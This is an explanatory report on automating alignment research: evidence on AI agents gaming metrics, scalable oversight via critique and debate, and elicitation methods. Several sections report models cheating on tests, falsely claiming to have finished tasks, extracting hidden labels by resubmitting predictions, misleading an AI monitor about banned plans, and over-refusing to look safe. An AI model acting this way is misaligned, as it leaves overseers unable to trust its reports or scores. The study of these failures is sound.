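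Greenblatt also saw Opus 4.6 cheat often, in more than half of its attempts at some kinds of very hard task. AI reviewers helped, but the write-ups sometimes convinced them that a model had achieved something it had not, occasionally even when he had told them to look for exactly that kind of cheating. Their ratings could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because the attempts that involved cheating achieved less but looked better. This resembles the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which higher scores go with worse work.

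He calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He doubts that the models are pursuing a hidden plan, and mainly blames training that rewards apparent success on tasks that graders cannot check properly. He gave about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be much smaller within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the answer, which describes conceptual alignment research fairly well.

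This is mainly the experience of one researcher, who says he pushes models to their limits, where such behaviour is most common. The Opus 4.8 agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues showed no sign of misrepresenting their experiments, so overselling may depend a good deal on the model and the task.

Developers publish results from their own tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Bowkis and colleagues cite cards from spring 2026 on how models behave when a coding task is impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. According to Greenblatt, Anthropic's Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to. These figures come from different conditions, so they can't be used to rank the models by honesty, and both companies have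 since released newer models.

An impossible task is an extreme case, because a model can only appear to succeed at it by cheating or lying. The rates should be much lower on ordinary tasks. But alignment researchers often do not know whether what they are asking for is possible. If a company asks its AI system for evidence that a new model is safe, and the model is unsafe, no honest work can provide it.

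### Wanting to please and lacking the ability

A model may produce bad research because training has led it to aim for approval, or because it cannot do better. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, treats these as separate problems with handing alignment research to AI. He suggests that lack of ability could be the more dangerous because it is harder to see. People notice models overselling their work even on fairly easy tasks, so developers have a chance to fix it. If they do, the models might seem honest and well behaved but still be unable to solve hard alignment problems reliably, and might produce solutions that look right both to people and to themselves.

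It can be hard to tell the two causes apart, and Greenblatt says he is often unsure. A simple test is to ask. When he asked a model whether it had followed all its instructions, it typically replied at once that it had not. It could evidently recognise the gap, so inability does not explain why it had reported success. If a model goes on defending a faulty argument after someone questions it directly, the cause may be either one. A better test is to change what the model gains from a bad answer, as Wen and colleagues did when they rewarded correct answers. Their models became more accurate, so at least part of the earlier failure was not a fixed limit on what the models could learn to do. (A model that deliberately performs badly would need different tests.)

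The remedies differ too. A reward that is harder to game should reduce bad work of the first kind. It will not by itself supply an idea that the model cannot produce, though it may stop a developer from accepting a bad substitute. A model that flagged its uncertainty would be valuable for avoiding such substitutes, but Greenblatt almost never saw a model flag doubts about the quality of its own work unprompted.

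Making models honest would not remove the effect of selection either. If a developer has an honest but mediocre system write 1,000 safety arguments and keeps the one reviewers like best, this selects for the mistakes that reviewers find most convincing. In the first illustration, the evaluator overrated the winning proposal by 2.3 units even though nobody tried to please her.

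## Drawing out research where success can be measured

A developer could avoid much of the trouble with human judges by choosing research questions whose answers a computer can score. An AI agent can then propose a method, test it, read the score and try again without waiting for a reviewer. This is the easiest case for premise 3, that training or selecting on a judgement brings out the good work a model is capable of. Two Anthropic experiments from 2026 tried this approach on alignment research.

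### Recovering a performance gap

People may one day have to train models that know more than they do, using feedback that is often wrong. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies a small-scale version of this problem, with a small language model as the teacher and one about eight times larger as the student. The teacher labels examples, for instance by picking the better of two chat answers, and the student trains on those labels, many of which are wrong. The research problem is to find a training method that lets the student do better than its teacher, ideally as well as if all the labels had been correct.

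The measure is called performance gap recovered, or PGR. If w is the teacher's accuracy, c is the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels, and s is the accuracy of a student trained with the method under test, then

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w).

In an invented example, the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A method that gets the student to 65% has recovered 5 points of the 20-point gap, which is a PGR of 0.25. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

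Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best method reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, about 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. On the invented scale, those scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy. The agents cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour each, including the computing for their experiments.

The agents shared findings and code, and each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without the suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that they still achieved almost triple the human score.

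One of the simpler methods trained the student on the half of the examples that the teacher was surest about, then on all of them, and recovered 0.68 of the gap. A stranger one, which recovered 0.75, favoured examples whose labels matched how the student already grouped similar texts internally. Wen and colleagues could still understand all the methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. This modestly supports the idea that judging research is easier than producing it, although the researchers also had a score to help them judge.

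The comparison somewhat favours the agents. The two humans tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had more hours to do it. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to the test that produced the final figure, so some of the 0.97 may come from picking lucky results. Tests on other data are better evidence of how good the methods are.

### How the agents gamed the measure

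Wen and colleagues describe four ways in which agents raised the score without solving the research problem.

- **Shortcuts in the data.** On a set of mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. On a coding task, an agent worked out which programs came from the same language model, and which groups contained more correct ones.
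- **Lucky runs.** An agent trained a model many times with different random numbers, kept the version that scored best and used it to train the next generation.
- **Extracting the answers.** Agents changed one prediction, resubmitted the whole set and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of.
- **Running the code.** The student was supposed to judge whether programs were correct. Agents wrote tests and ran the programs instead.

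The third trick would have had little effect on the score. In a test of 1,000 examples, five extra correct answers add at most half a percentage point. The shortcuts are more serious because they can produce a high score with no progress on learning from a weak teacher.

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the setup, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating, and that the results are still valid.

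Testing on unfamiliar data, the usual remedy for shortcuts, was not enough either. The researchers used harder problems or problems from other sources, but in mathematics and coding the shortcuts worked on those too. So they ran the main experiment on chat preferences, where they had found the data harder to exploit, and used mathematics and coding only to test finished methods.

### Whether the methods carried over

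The best method from the chat task recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. In coding, the best human-tuned method recovered about half as much. Another leading method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher in coding. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code. In these tests the researchers could adjust a method's settings but not its design.

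Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, where it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report describes it as one of the top performers and gives it a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, well below 0.97. So nobody has shown that the best method fails at full scale. The researchers suspect they drew too little information from the larger model's own preferences, and they had tried only one simple way of doing so. They also say the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given, which would make such failures common.

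### Ten known faults

The second experiment, this report's opening example of alignment research, now has a revised version. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents one fault at a time to reduce in a small open model.

Four AI "librarians" first survey the published methods. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then work on the fault in parallel. Each reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, picks a method, and writes a short paper describing it before any results exist. One AI monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. Another rejects the method if its code doesn't match its paper. The agent trains the target model for about half an hour, a separate program scores the result, and the agent shares it with the others. The agent repeats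 this process for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop improving.

Each fault has three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculate what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closes. They combine these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on one of two benchmarks and 10% on the other gets 30%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved gets zero overall. The table gives the best method's result for each fault, from the first version of the paper by Chen and colleagues.

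| Fault | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% |
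| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

### Did the models really improve?

High scores on benchmarks that the agents were trying to raise would prove little, so the researchers ran three further checks. First, for each of the ten faults, they used another benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten. Second, they applied a leading method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted.

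The third check was Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI auditor invents situations meant to provoke the fault and an AI judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where higher is worse. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every fault and length of conversation. This is the strongest of the three checks because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods in this part of the study. But its reliability depends on the auditor and judge, both of which were Claude Sonnet 4.6.

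For two faults, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different places on the leaderboard.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception, audit score | Prompt injection, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One-tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from moving from the bottom to the middle of the leaderboard. The winning method for deception closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks but left the model with a poor audit score. The benchmarks may be unable to produce further general improvement, or such small models may not be able to improve much more after half an hour of training. With only four methods for each fault, the researchers cannot rule out that returns keep rising slowly.

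Using several benchmarks at once was essential, because gains on one benchmark mostly failed to carry over to others. When a team of agents worked on a single prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark the team had not worked on, and worsened results on a third. Three teams that each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark also made large gains on their own benchmark, but almost none on average on other benchmarks.

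Refusing more requests is another easy way for a model to look safe. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, agents tried to reduce ten faults at once, and the researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. The best accepted version scored 21.6 on a combined measure, while the best rejected one scored 48.0. Of 73 rejections, 69 were at least partly for excessive refusal. This check worked because the researchers had foreseen the problem and built in a test for it, which they could not do for the tricks in the weak-to-strong study.

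Agents also cheated less often here, or at least were caught less often. An AI monitor reviewed all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. The figure excludes any cheating that the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

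In the part of the study closest to a developer's actual plans, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little data, but Petri was now the target, so it was no longer an independent check. The result also covers only the ten faults, and the early version had already had some alignment training. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether such gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

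### The comparison with 28 researchers

To compare the agents with people, the team collected 30 written ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the ten faults. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea. The team then carried out each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The ideas covered seven faults, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. On jailbreaks, the best agent method closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. On sycophancy, the figures were 26% and 12%. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pull ahead.

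The humans, however, submitted one written plan without seeing a score or being able to revise it. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. The scoring also puts untested plans at a disadvantage, because the whole score drops to zero if one benchmark fails to improve. Every human idea for reward hacking and social bias scored zero. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison, and that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

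For deception, the best human and the best agent proposed the same basic method, which was to train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. Their proposals differed mainly in refinements, which suggests that the chance to revise could matter a lot. But revision can't explain everything, because on reward hacking the agents were ahead almost from their first attempt.

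The team also gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and compared them with 30 runs that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which shows that the agents did not need an expert to choose a direction for them on these problems. They still depended on human ideas, because both groups read the same published research. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one known approach.

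### What changed between the versions

The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Replacing "reliably" with "well-characterized" narrows the title's claim to failures that people already know how to measure, a limit the abstract had included from the start.

Other changes make the claims more modest. The first version said that the methods reduced faults "while preserving general capability", and the later one says "largely preserving". The data support the weaker wording. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and the capability check was too imprecise to reject drops of that size. The abstract now also says that the human researchers developed "one-shot methods", meaning that they had no chance to revise them.

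The last change concerns what decides whether a fix works. In the first version, it was "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". In the later version, it is "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment", which is more accurate because people chose the benchmarks and AI models grade some of them. The blog version by Chen and colleagues has the newer "largely preserving" in its summary but keeps the old title and the "objective benchmark". The main results are the same in every version, and in the latest text the agents still "reliably" raise their scores.

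### How far this supports premise 3

Both experiments show that existing models can produce useful alignment research when they have a good measure of success to work towards. Some of their methods still worked on tests the agents had never seen. This supports premise 3, but the evidence comes from giving agents feedback and selecting their best results. Neither team used the scores to train the agents. Such training might make the agents better at research, or better at the kind of trick that Wen and colleagues kept having to block.

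We also can't tell from the experiments how much good work the agents left undone. Performance depended heavily on the setup. Wen and colleagues got worse results when they imposed a fixed sequence of steps, and much worse ones when they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded principled did not work. They could tell because they had a score for comparing setups. A developer who had only reviewers' impressions would find it much harder to identify better setups.

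The score did not remove the need for human judgement either. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that it measured the right fault. That one check can then serve for 150 methods, which saves a great deal of reviewing, but any flaw in the benchmark affects all of them. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing the measures. Anthropic says the weak-to-strong result does not mean its models are general-purpose alignment scientists, because it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

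### Should alignment research aim at numbers?

If agents do so well with a score, researchers have a reason to create more scores. Before either experiment, Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had argued for this in alignment auditing, which means searching a model for hidden goals and other worrying behaviour. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) complains that alignment researchers often cannot say what would count as progress. As a result, he says, newcomers don't know what to work on, a few leading figures decide what matters, and people argue about whether a line of research is working because nobody can measure it.

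Marks proposes using test models in which researchers have planted a fault. An AI agent audits the model many times, with and without a particular tool, and the tool counts as progress if the agent finds the fault more often with it. For example, he would test whether a tool that compares two versions of a model helps an agent discover that training on insecure code has made one of them broadly misaligned. At present, he says, a researcher who built such a tool would mostly apply it to some models and see whether the output looked right.

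Marks gives large caveats. His team had only one good test model for full audits, so they used it both to develop the agent and to evaluate it. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and the tests will have to change as models do. In the comments, he estimates that building the test model took 8 to 12 person-months, though he thinks he could now build another in 1.5 to 3.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected strongly. He argued that great science produces new concepts, which nobody can score against the old ones, and that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. Physicists after Galileo, for example, would not have known which metric would lead them to Newton's or Einstein's theories. He also thinks alignment is a problem partly because machine learning researchers pursue better scores instead of explaining how their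 systems think. He wants young researchers to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and fears that if they were given a metric, they would learn to optimise somebody else's proxy. In his view, "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because they mislead people.

Marks agreed with that last point, but said that he was proposing one particular metric, which he had thought about for a long time, and that Ngo had not shown what was wrong with it. He said Ngo's argument would count against setting any concrete problem in advance, with or without a metric. He also denied that measurement and understanding are opposed, because solving a problem that nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. Atomic physicists did this in 1945 by causing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

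Two other commenters did discuss the metric itself. Ryan Greenblatt, who broadly supported the proposal, worried that the test models would differ too much from the systems he most fears. Simply provoking current models works well because they are bad at hiding their aims, but he did not expect it to work on those systems. Fabien Roger thought the hard and valuable part was building good test models. In his experience, a tool tends either to work on a given model or to fail completely, so he cared little about raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%.

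Marks has the stronger argument about auditing, because finding a planted fault is a real achievement and a tool that never helps is probably not much use. Ngo's objection is stronger against relying on measurable targets for all alignment research. The agents in both experiments improved methods for problems that people had already defined, and on sycophancy they rarely tried anything beyond one published approach. Someone had to think of training a strong model on a weak model's labels before anyone could compute a PGR. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. Their agents have nothing to work towards if a new fault appears in a more capable model and nobody has written a benchmark for it.

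## Getting good work on questions humans judge badly

Some alignment questions have no benchmark, and people misjudge the answers in ways that a model trained on their judgements would learn to exploit. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two routes to good work on such questions. One is scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge well alone. The other is to train a model on related tasks that people can judge and rely on the skill carrying over to the tasks they can't.

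A developer could also start with simpler improvements, such as choosing and training its evaluators more carefully or making agents point out the most important decisions in their work. It could also use a structured procedure such as the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions separately and revise them after seeing the others'. Bowkis and colleagues expect these steps to fall short, because they see human judgement itself as the limit.

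### Critique, smaller questions and debate

The hypothetical probe that scored 96% at detecting lies can show how scalable oversight would work. Suppose the agent's paper concludes that developers can use the probe to check whether their next model is honest, and the evaluator has not noticed that every lie in the data comes from the con man.

The simplest way to help an evaluator is to have a second AI system critique the paper. It might report that all the liars in the data are con men. The evaluator can confirm this by looking at the data, without having to think of the objection herself. But a critic can also invent faults, or bury the fatal one among many trivial ones, as an AI reviewer did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

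She can also split the judgement into parts. Instead of asking whether developers can rely on the probe, she asks four smaller questions:

- Does the code do what the paper says it does?
- Does a second run also give about 96%?
- Do the two sets of conversations differ in anything besides lying?
- Do lies told on instruction look the same inside a model as lies it tells for its own reasons?

Different people or AI systems can answer these, and she combines the answers. The first three are much easier than the original question, but the last is not.

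In a debate, one AI system argues that developers can rely on the probe and another argues that they can't. Suppose the defender says the conversations are varied, and the opponent replies that only con men lie in them. The defender then claims that the probe also caught a lying doctor, and the opponent asks to see that conversation. The dispute now depends on one fact, which the evaluator can look up. Bowkis and colleagues describe the hope that she might recognise a flawed paper by judging a single crucial step. The method works only if false conclusions have a weak point that an opponent can find and she can understand.

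All this takes time, so developers would not do it for every piece of work. Carlsmith suggests using a time-consuming process on some of the work, training a model to imitate its verdicts, and using that model to judge the rest. The model would presumably copy any mistake the process makes regularly.

### Whether weaker judges benefit

Early experiments often compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer. The experimenters usually told the expert which answer to defend, and half the time it was the wrong one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) surveys these experiments and reports that judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and so became less accurate. Debate looked good by comparison, especially on questions about a text that the debaters could quote but the judge could not see. Its advantage shrank when the judge could read the text, as someone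 evaluating a research paper normally can.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this harder case, where the judge sees everything. A strong AI model, the proposer, answers a question and argues for its answer. The same model, acting as a critic, decides whether it agrees and gives its reasons. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition there is no critic, and the proposer still argues for its own answer. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known answers.

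If 70% of answers are right, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for a verdict is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of those verdicts that are right and R is the share of answers deserving that verdict that receive it. The judge that approves everything gets about 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

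| Task | Strong model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
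| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, but was still significant. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10 points, while it wrongly rejected about as many good answers as before. This helps a developer who cares more about precision than recall. In the earlier illustration, 10% of proposals are good and evaluators accept 80% of those. Lowering the false acceptance rate from 20% to 10% would raise the share of accepted work that is good from 31% to 47%, which is still far too low for a safety case.

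In the pairs that benefited, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was about as good as the judge. Those judges also became much less likely to check the answer once they had a critique, and tended to treat the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Still, a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

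Longer arguments had no measurable benefit, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit with fewer resources. Rebuttals may still be useful, because these models weren't trained to debate, and training a model against an opponent that attacks its claims might teach it to make better ones.

The judges in this experiment were AI models, and a critic could support its objection with definite evidence, such as an input on which a program fails. A critic could support some objections to the lie-detection paper this way, but not the objection that a capable model's own lies will look different inside the model. Elasky and colleagues only hypothesise that their result would carry over to fuzzier questions.

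*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a test of human judges using debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to understand. Judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debates and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028). Their accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this rise does not support the paper's claim that the benefit carried over. Weaker AI models became more accurate in some settings and less accurate in others. After the debates, the human judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time, so their judgements would be a poor basis for accepting research.

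Very weak judges may do better when AIs try to agree than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a shared conclusion. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, the weakest AI judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper attributes this to weak judges being able to follow an agreed line of reasoning more easily than they can settle a sophisticated argument. That seems plausible, but if both consultants make the same mistake, their agreement will hide it from the judge.

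The evidence for scalable oversight is encouraging but patchy, and it comes mostly from questions with definite answers. Elasky and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared four oversight games and found that debate worked best for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system it oversees. But in every game, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

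### The judgement left in the parts

Carlsmith doubts that splitting a task into many small ones and having AI systems debate each point can make up for a large lack of expertise. Even with this help, a huge team of ordinary crowd workers would still seem poorly placed to evaluate new research in string theory. He adds that a developer at first only needs to judge research at the level of the best human experts, which he expects to be much easier than judging research far beyond human ability.

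Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the parts will themselves be hard to supervise. To assess whether a new model is scheming, someone might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned test model is. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. Existing proposals assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. (They also say little about how to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another, which is a separate difficulty.)

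This is a serious limit, but splitting is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole. In the lie-detection example, the evaluator would at least learn that her verdict depends on whether real lies resemble acted ones. She could then ask for experiments to test this, or accept only the narrower claim that the probe recognises acted lies. As Bowkis and colleagues say, it is an open question whether the hard parts of alignment research usually become easier to judge when split.

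### Training on what people can judge

The other route is to train a model on work people can judge and look for evidence that it will also do well on harder work they can't. Carlsmith illustrates this with physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can check answers only at levels 1 and 2. They train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that a model trained on both levels would also do well on level 3.

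Bowkis and colleagues suggest an example from alignment research in which the target task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Such designs are hard to score, so a developer could instead train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and score those predictions exactly. To predict well, the agent may have to learn what makes models honest or dishonest, and that knowledge could help it design better experiments.

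Another version of the same idea is to train a model to imitate a good researcher, using her past work. If the model produced what she would produce, a developer might trust it on questions where nobody can check the output. Carlsmith is very uncertain whether this would work, particularly given how little any one researcher has written, but thinks developers could investigate it by experiment.

### Clymer's answer to "garbage in, garbage out"

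Sceptics such as Wentworth and Yudkowsky argue that people want AI help with alignment because they don't know how to do it themselves, so a model trained on human judgement will repeat human mistakes in a convincing form. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* (2025), Joshua Clymer calls this problem "garbage-in, garbage-out" and thinks developers may be able to avoid it.

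Clymer proposes training agents to improve their beliefs as well as the best human researchers do, and to report accurately what they find. People would grade how an agent investigates a question rather than whether it reaches the answer they favour. They would check whether it changed its mind when the evidence changed and whether it noticed the important uncertainties. For example, a grader who doesn't know whether an agent's lie detector works could still reward the agent for testing it on a truthful con man.

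An agent could also pick up its graders' opinions. Clymer would therefore choose questions on which graders have few preconceptions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid ones such as whether guns should be legal. He would train several agents under slightly different conditions. When the developer had to decide whether to deploy a model, these agents would do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate, and give a combined answer. He accepts that some bias would remain, but thinks the developer should follow the advice if it is better than what people would otherwise have concluded.

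Clymer states two conditions for the argument. The agents must not be "egregiously misaligned" at the start, meaning they mostly try to do their job, as human researchers do. They must also stay that way as their work becomes too complex to grade. An agent that is already working out how to get the highest score fails the first condition. It would appear to seek the truth during training and stop when doing so no longer raised its score. Clymer suggests that agents could watch one another for signs of drift and repair or report it.

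This is a good reply to the claim that a model can never learn more than its graders know. People often recognise a sensible way of investigating a question before they know the answer. But grading an investigation is also a fuzzy task. A grader who rewards agents for noticing uncertainties may end up rewarding long lists of caveats, like those the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study added when reviewers criticised them. The proposal also does not support premise 4, because Clymer explicitly excludes models that are playing the training game.

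Commenters on the post disputed its conditions. One argued that there are many possibilities between an agent that earnestly does its job and one that plots against its developers. An agent might have no settled goals, or goals that change with its surroundings, and a group of such agents might not correct one another in any useful direction. Clymer replied that people have the same failings, yet human institutions often improve over time, and that developers can probably make agents more dependable than most people. The commenter answered that we know how people tend to change their minds, but have little experience of how AI systems might.

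Clymer also argued that developers could at least train agents to imitate the most reasonable people, and that trusting faithful imitations would be no worse than trusting those people. That follows if the imitations are faithful, but another commenter pointed out that anyone able to make such imitations would already have more or less solved alignment.

### Three conditions that broke the methods

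Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how well such methods work under realistic difficulties. They used open Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters to decide whether statements were true. Some methods relied on easy examples. For instance, the researchers trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it on harder statements.

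Other methods, called unsupervised elicitation, work without any correct labels. One of them takes two copies of a prompt asking whether a claim is true, and adds the answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. It then searches the model's internal activity for a pattern that gives the two copies opposite and confident scores. Truth should produce such a pattern, since a claim and its denial cannot both be true. But other properties can too, such as whether a liberal would agree with the claim.

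The first difficulty was that some features of a statement stand out more than its truth. When the researchers added signs of sycophancy to school mathematics problems, or changed the punctuation and tense, the most noticeable changes made the methods less accurate. On statements about politics, most methods picked up political leaning instead of truth, even though the prompt was clearly about truth. A developer who used such a method to find sound alignment papers might find well-written ones instead.

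The second difficulty was imbalanced training data. Developers often want to detect something rare, such as a malicious action by an AI agent, and may have few or no examples of it. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe. The unsupervised methods did poorly even with equal numbers of safe and malicious sequences, partly because they reacted to features such as length. They often did worse when the numbers were unequal.

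Finally, some questions have no answer that the model could know. The researchers mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, on which a good method should have low confidence. The methods were often at least as confident about the value judgements as about the mathematics, and one marked every liberal answer as correct. Alignment research will contain many questions that nobody can yet answer, and an evaluator needs to know which ones they are.

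Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. They combined several probes into an ensemble, and trained probes on easy labelled examples and the unsupervised objective together. Both sometimes helped. For example, an ensemble avoided the political trap but failed on a similar test about offensive comments. No method did reliably well on all three difficulties.

The models were small, they answered without reasoning first, and some of the tests were artificial. The researchers did not try fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods like those Anthropic's agents developed, and they ignored scheming. The study therefore does not show that easy-to-hard training must fail, only that success on a tidy benchmark is weak evidence. Developers most need these methods where they have no answers to compare with, so a failure there could go unnoticed until it did serious harm.

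### What success on easier tasks can show

Bowkis and colleagues make a related objection to training on substitute tasks. An agent could learn to predict the results of honesty tests perfectly, but if those tests measure honesty poorly, it may have learned little about honesty. To find out whether the skill carries over to the real task, a developer needs either a theory that reliably predicts how training generalises or a way to evaluate the real task. The second option again requires scalable oversight.

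A commenter on Carlsmith's essay applied the same doubt to the three levels of difficulty. Training might teach a model to do good research or to do research that looks good to people, and the commenter expected the latter. Either model would get high marks at levels 1 and 2, where people judge well, but only the one that had learned to do good research would produce anything useful at level 3.

More tests at the easy levels would not settle this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be one that does good research or one that aims to look good, and that either kind would pass an easy test 95% of the time. The odds stay even however many of these tests the model passes. Now suppose the developer finds questions that usually fool its evaluators, but to which it knows the answers. A model that does good research answers them correctly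 80% of the time, and one that aims to look good does so 20% of the time. One right answer raises the odds that the model does good research to 4 to 1, and three independent ones raise them to 64 to 1.

### Tests with known answers

There are several proposals for supplying such questions. One is to use tasks that experts can judge but novices cannot. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and asking physicists from other fields to reproduce them with the model's help. Specialists already know the results, so the organisers can check whether critique, debate or some other method brings the non-specialists closer to the right answers. They could do the same with obscure parts of cryptography or computer science.

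Another proposal uses completed research that the model has never seen. For example, an agent whose training data ended before 2025 could not have read that training on insecure code makes models broadly misaligned. Researchers could ask it to investigate the question, have evaluators who don't know the result judge its conclusions, and then compare those judgements with the published result. Bowkis and colleagues would also give agents the notes, code and drafts from a finished project up to some point, and compare how agents and people continue from there. They suggest using the same material to find out which substitute tasks teach an agent the most. Older models would allow more of these tests, because more research has appeared since their training ended, but they may be too weak for researchers to learn much about current models from them.

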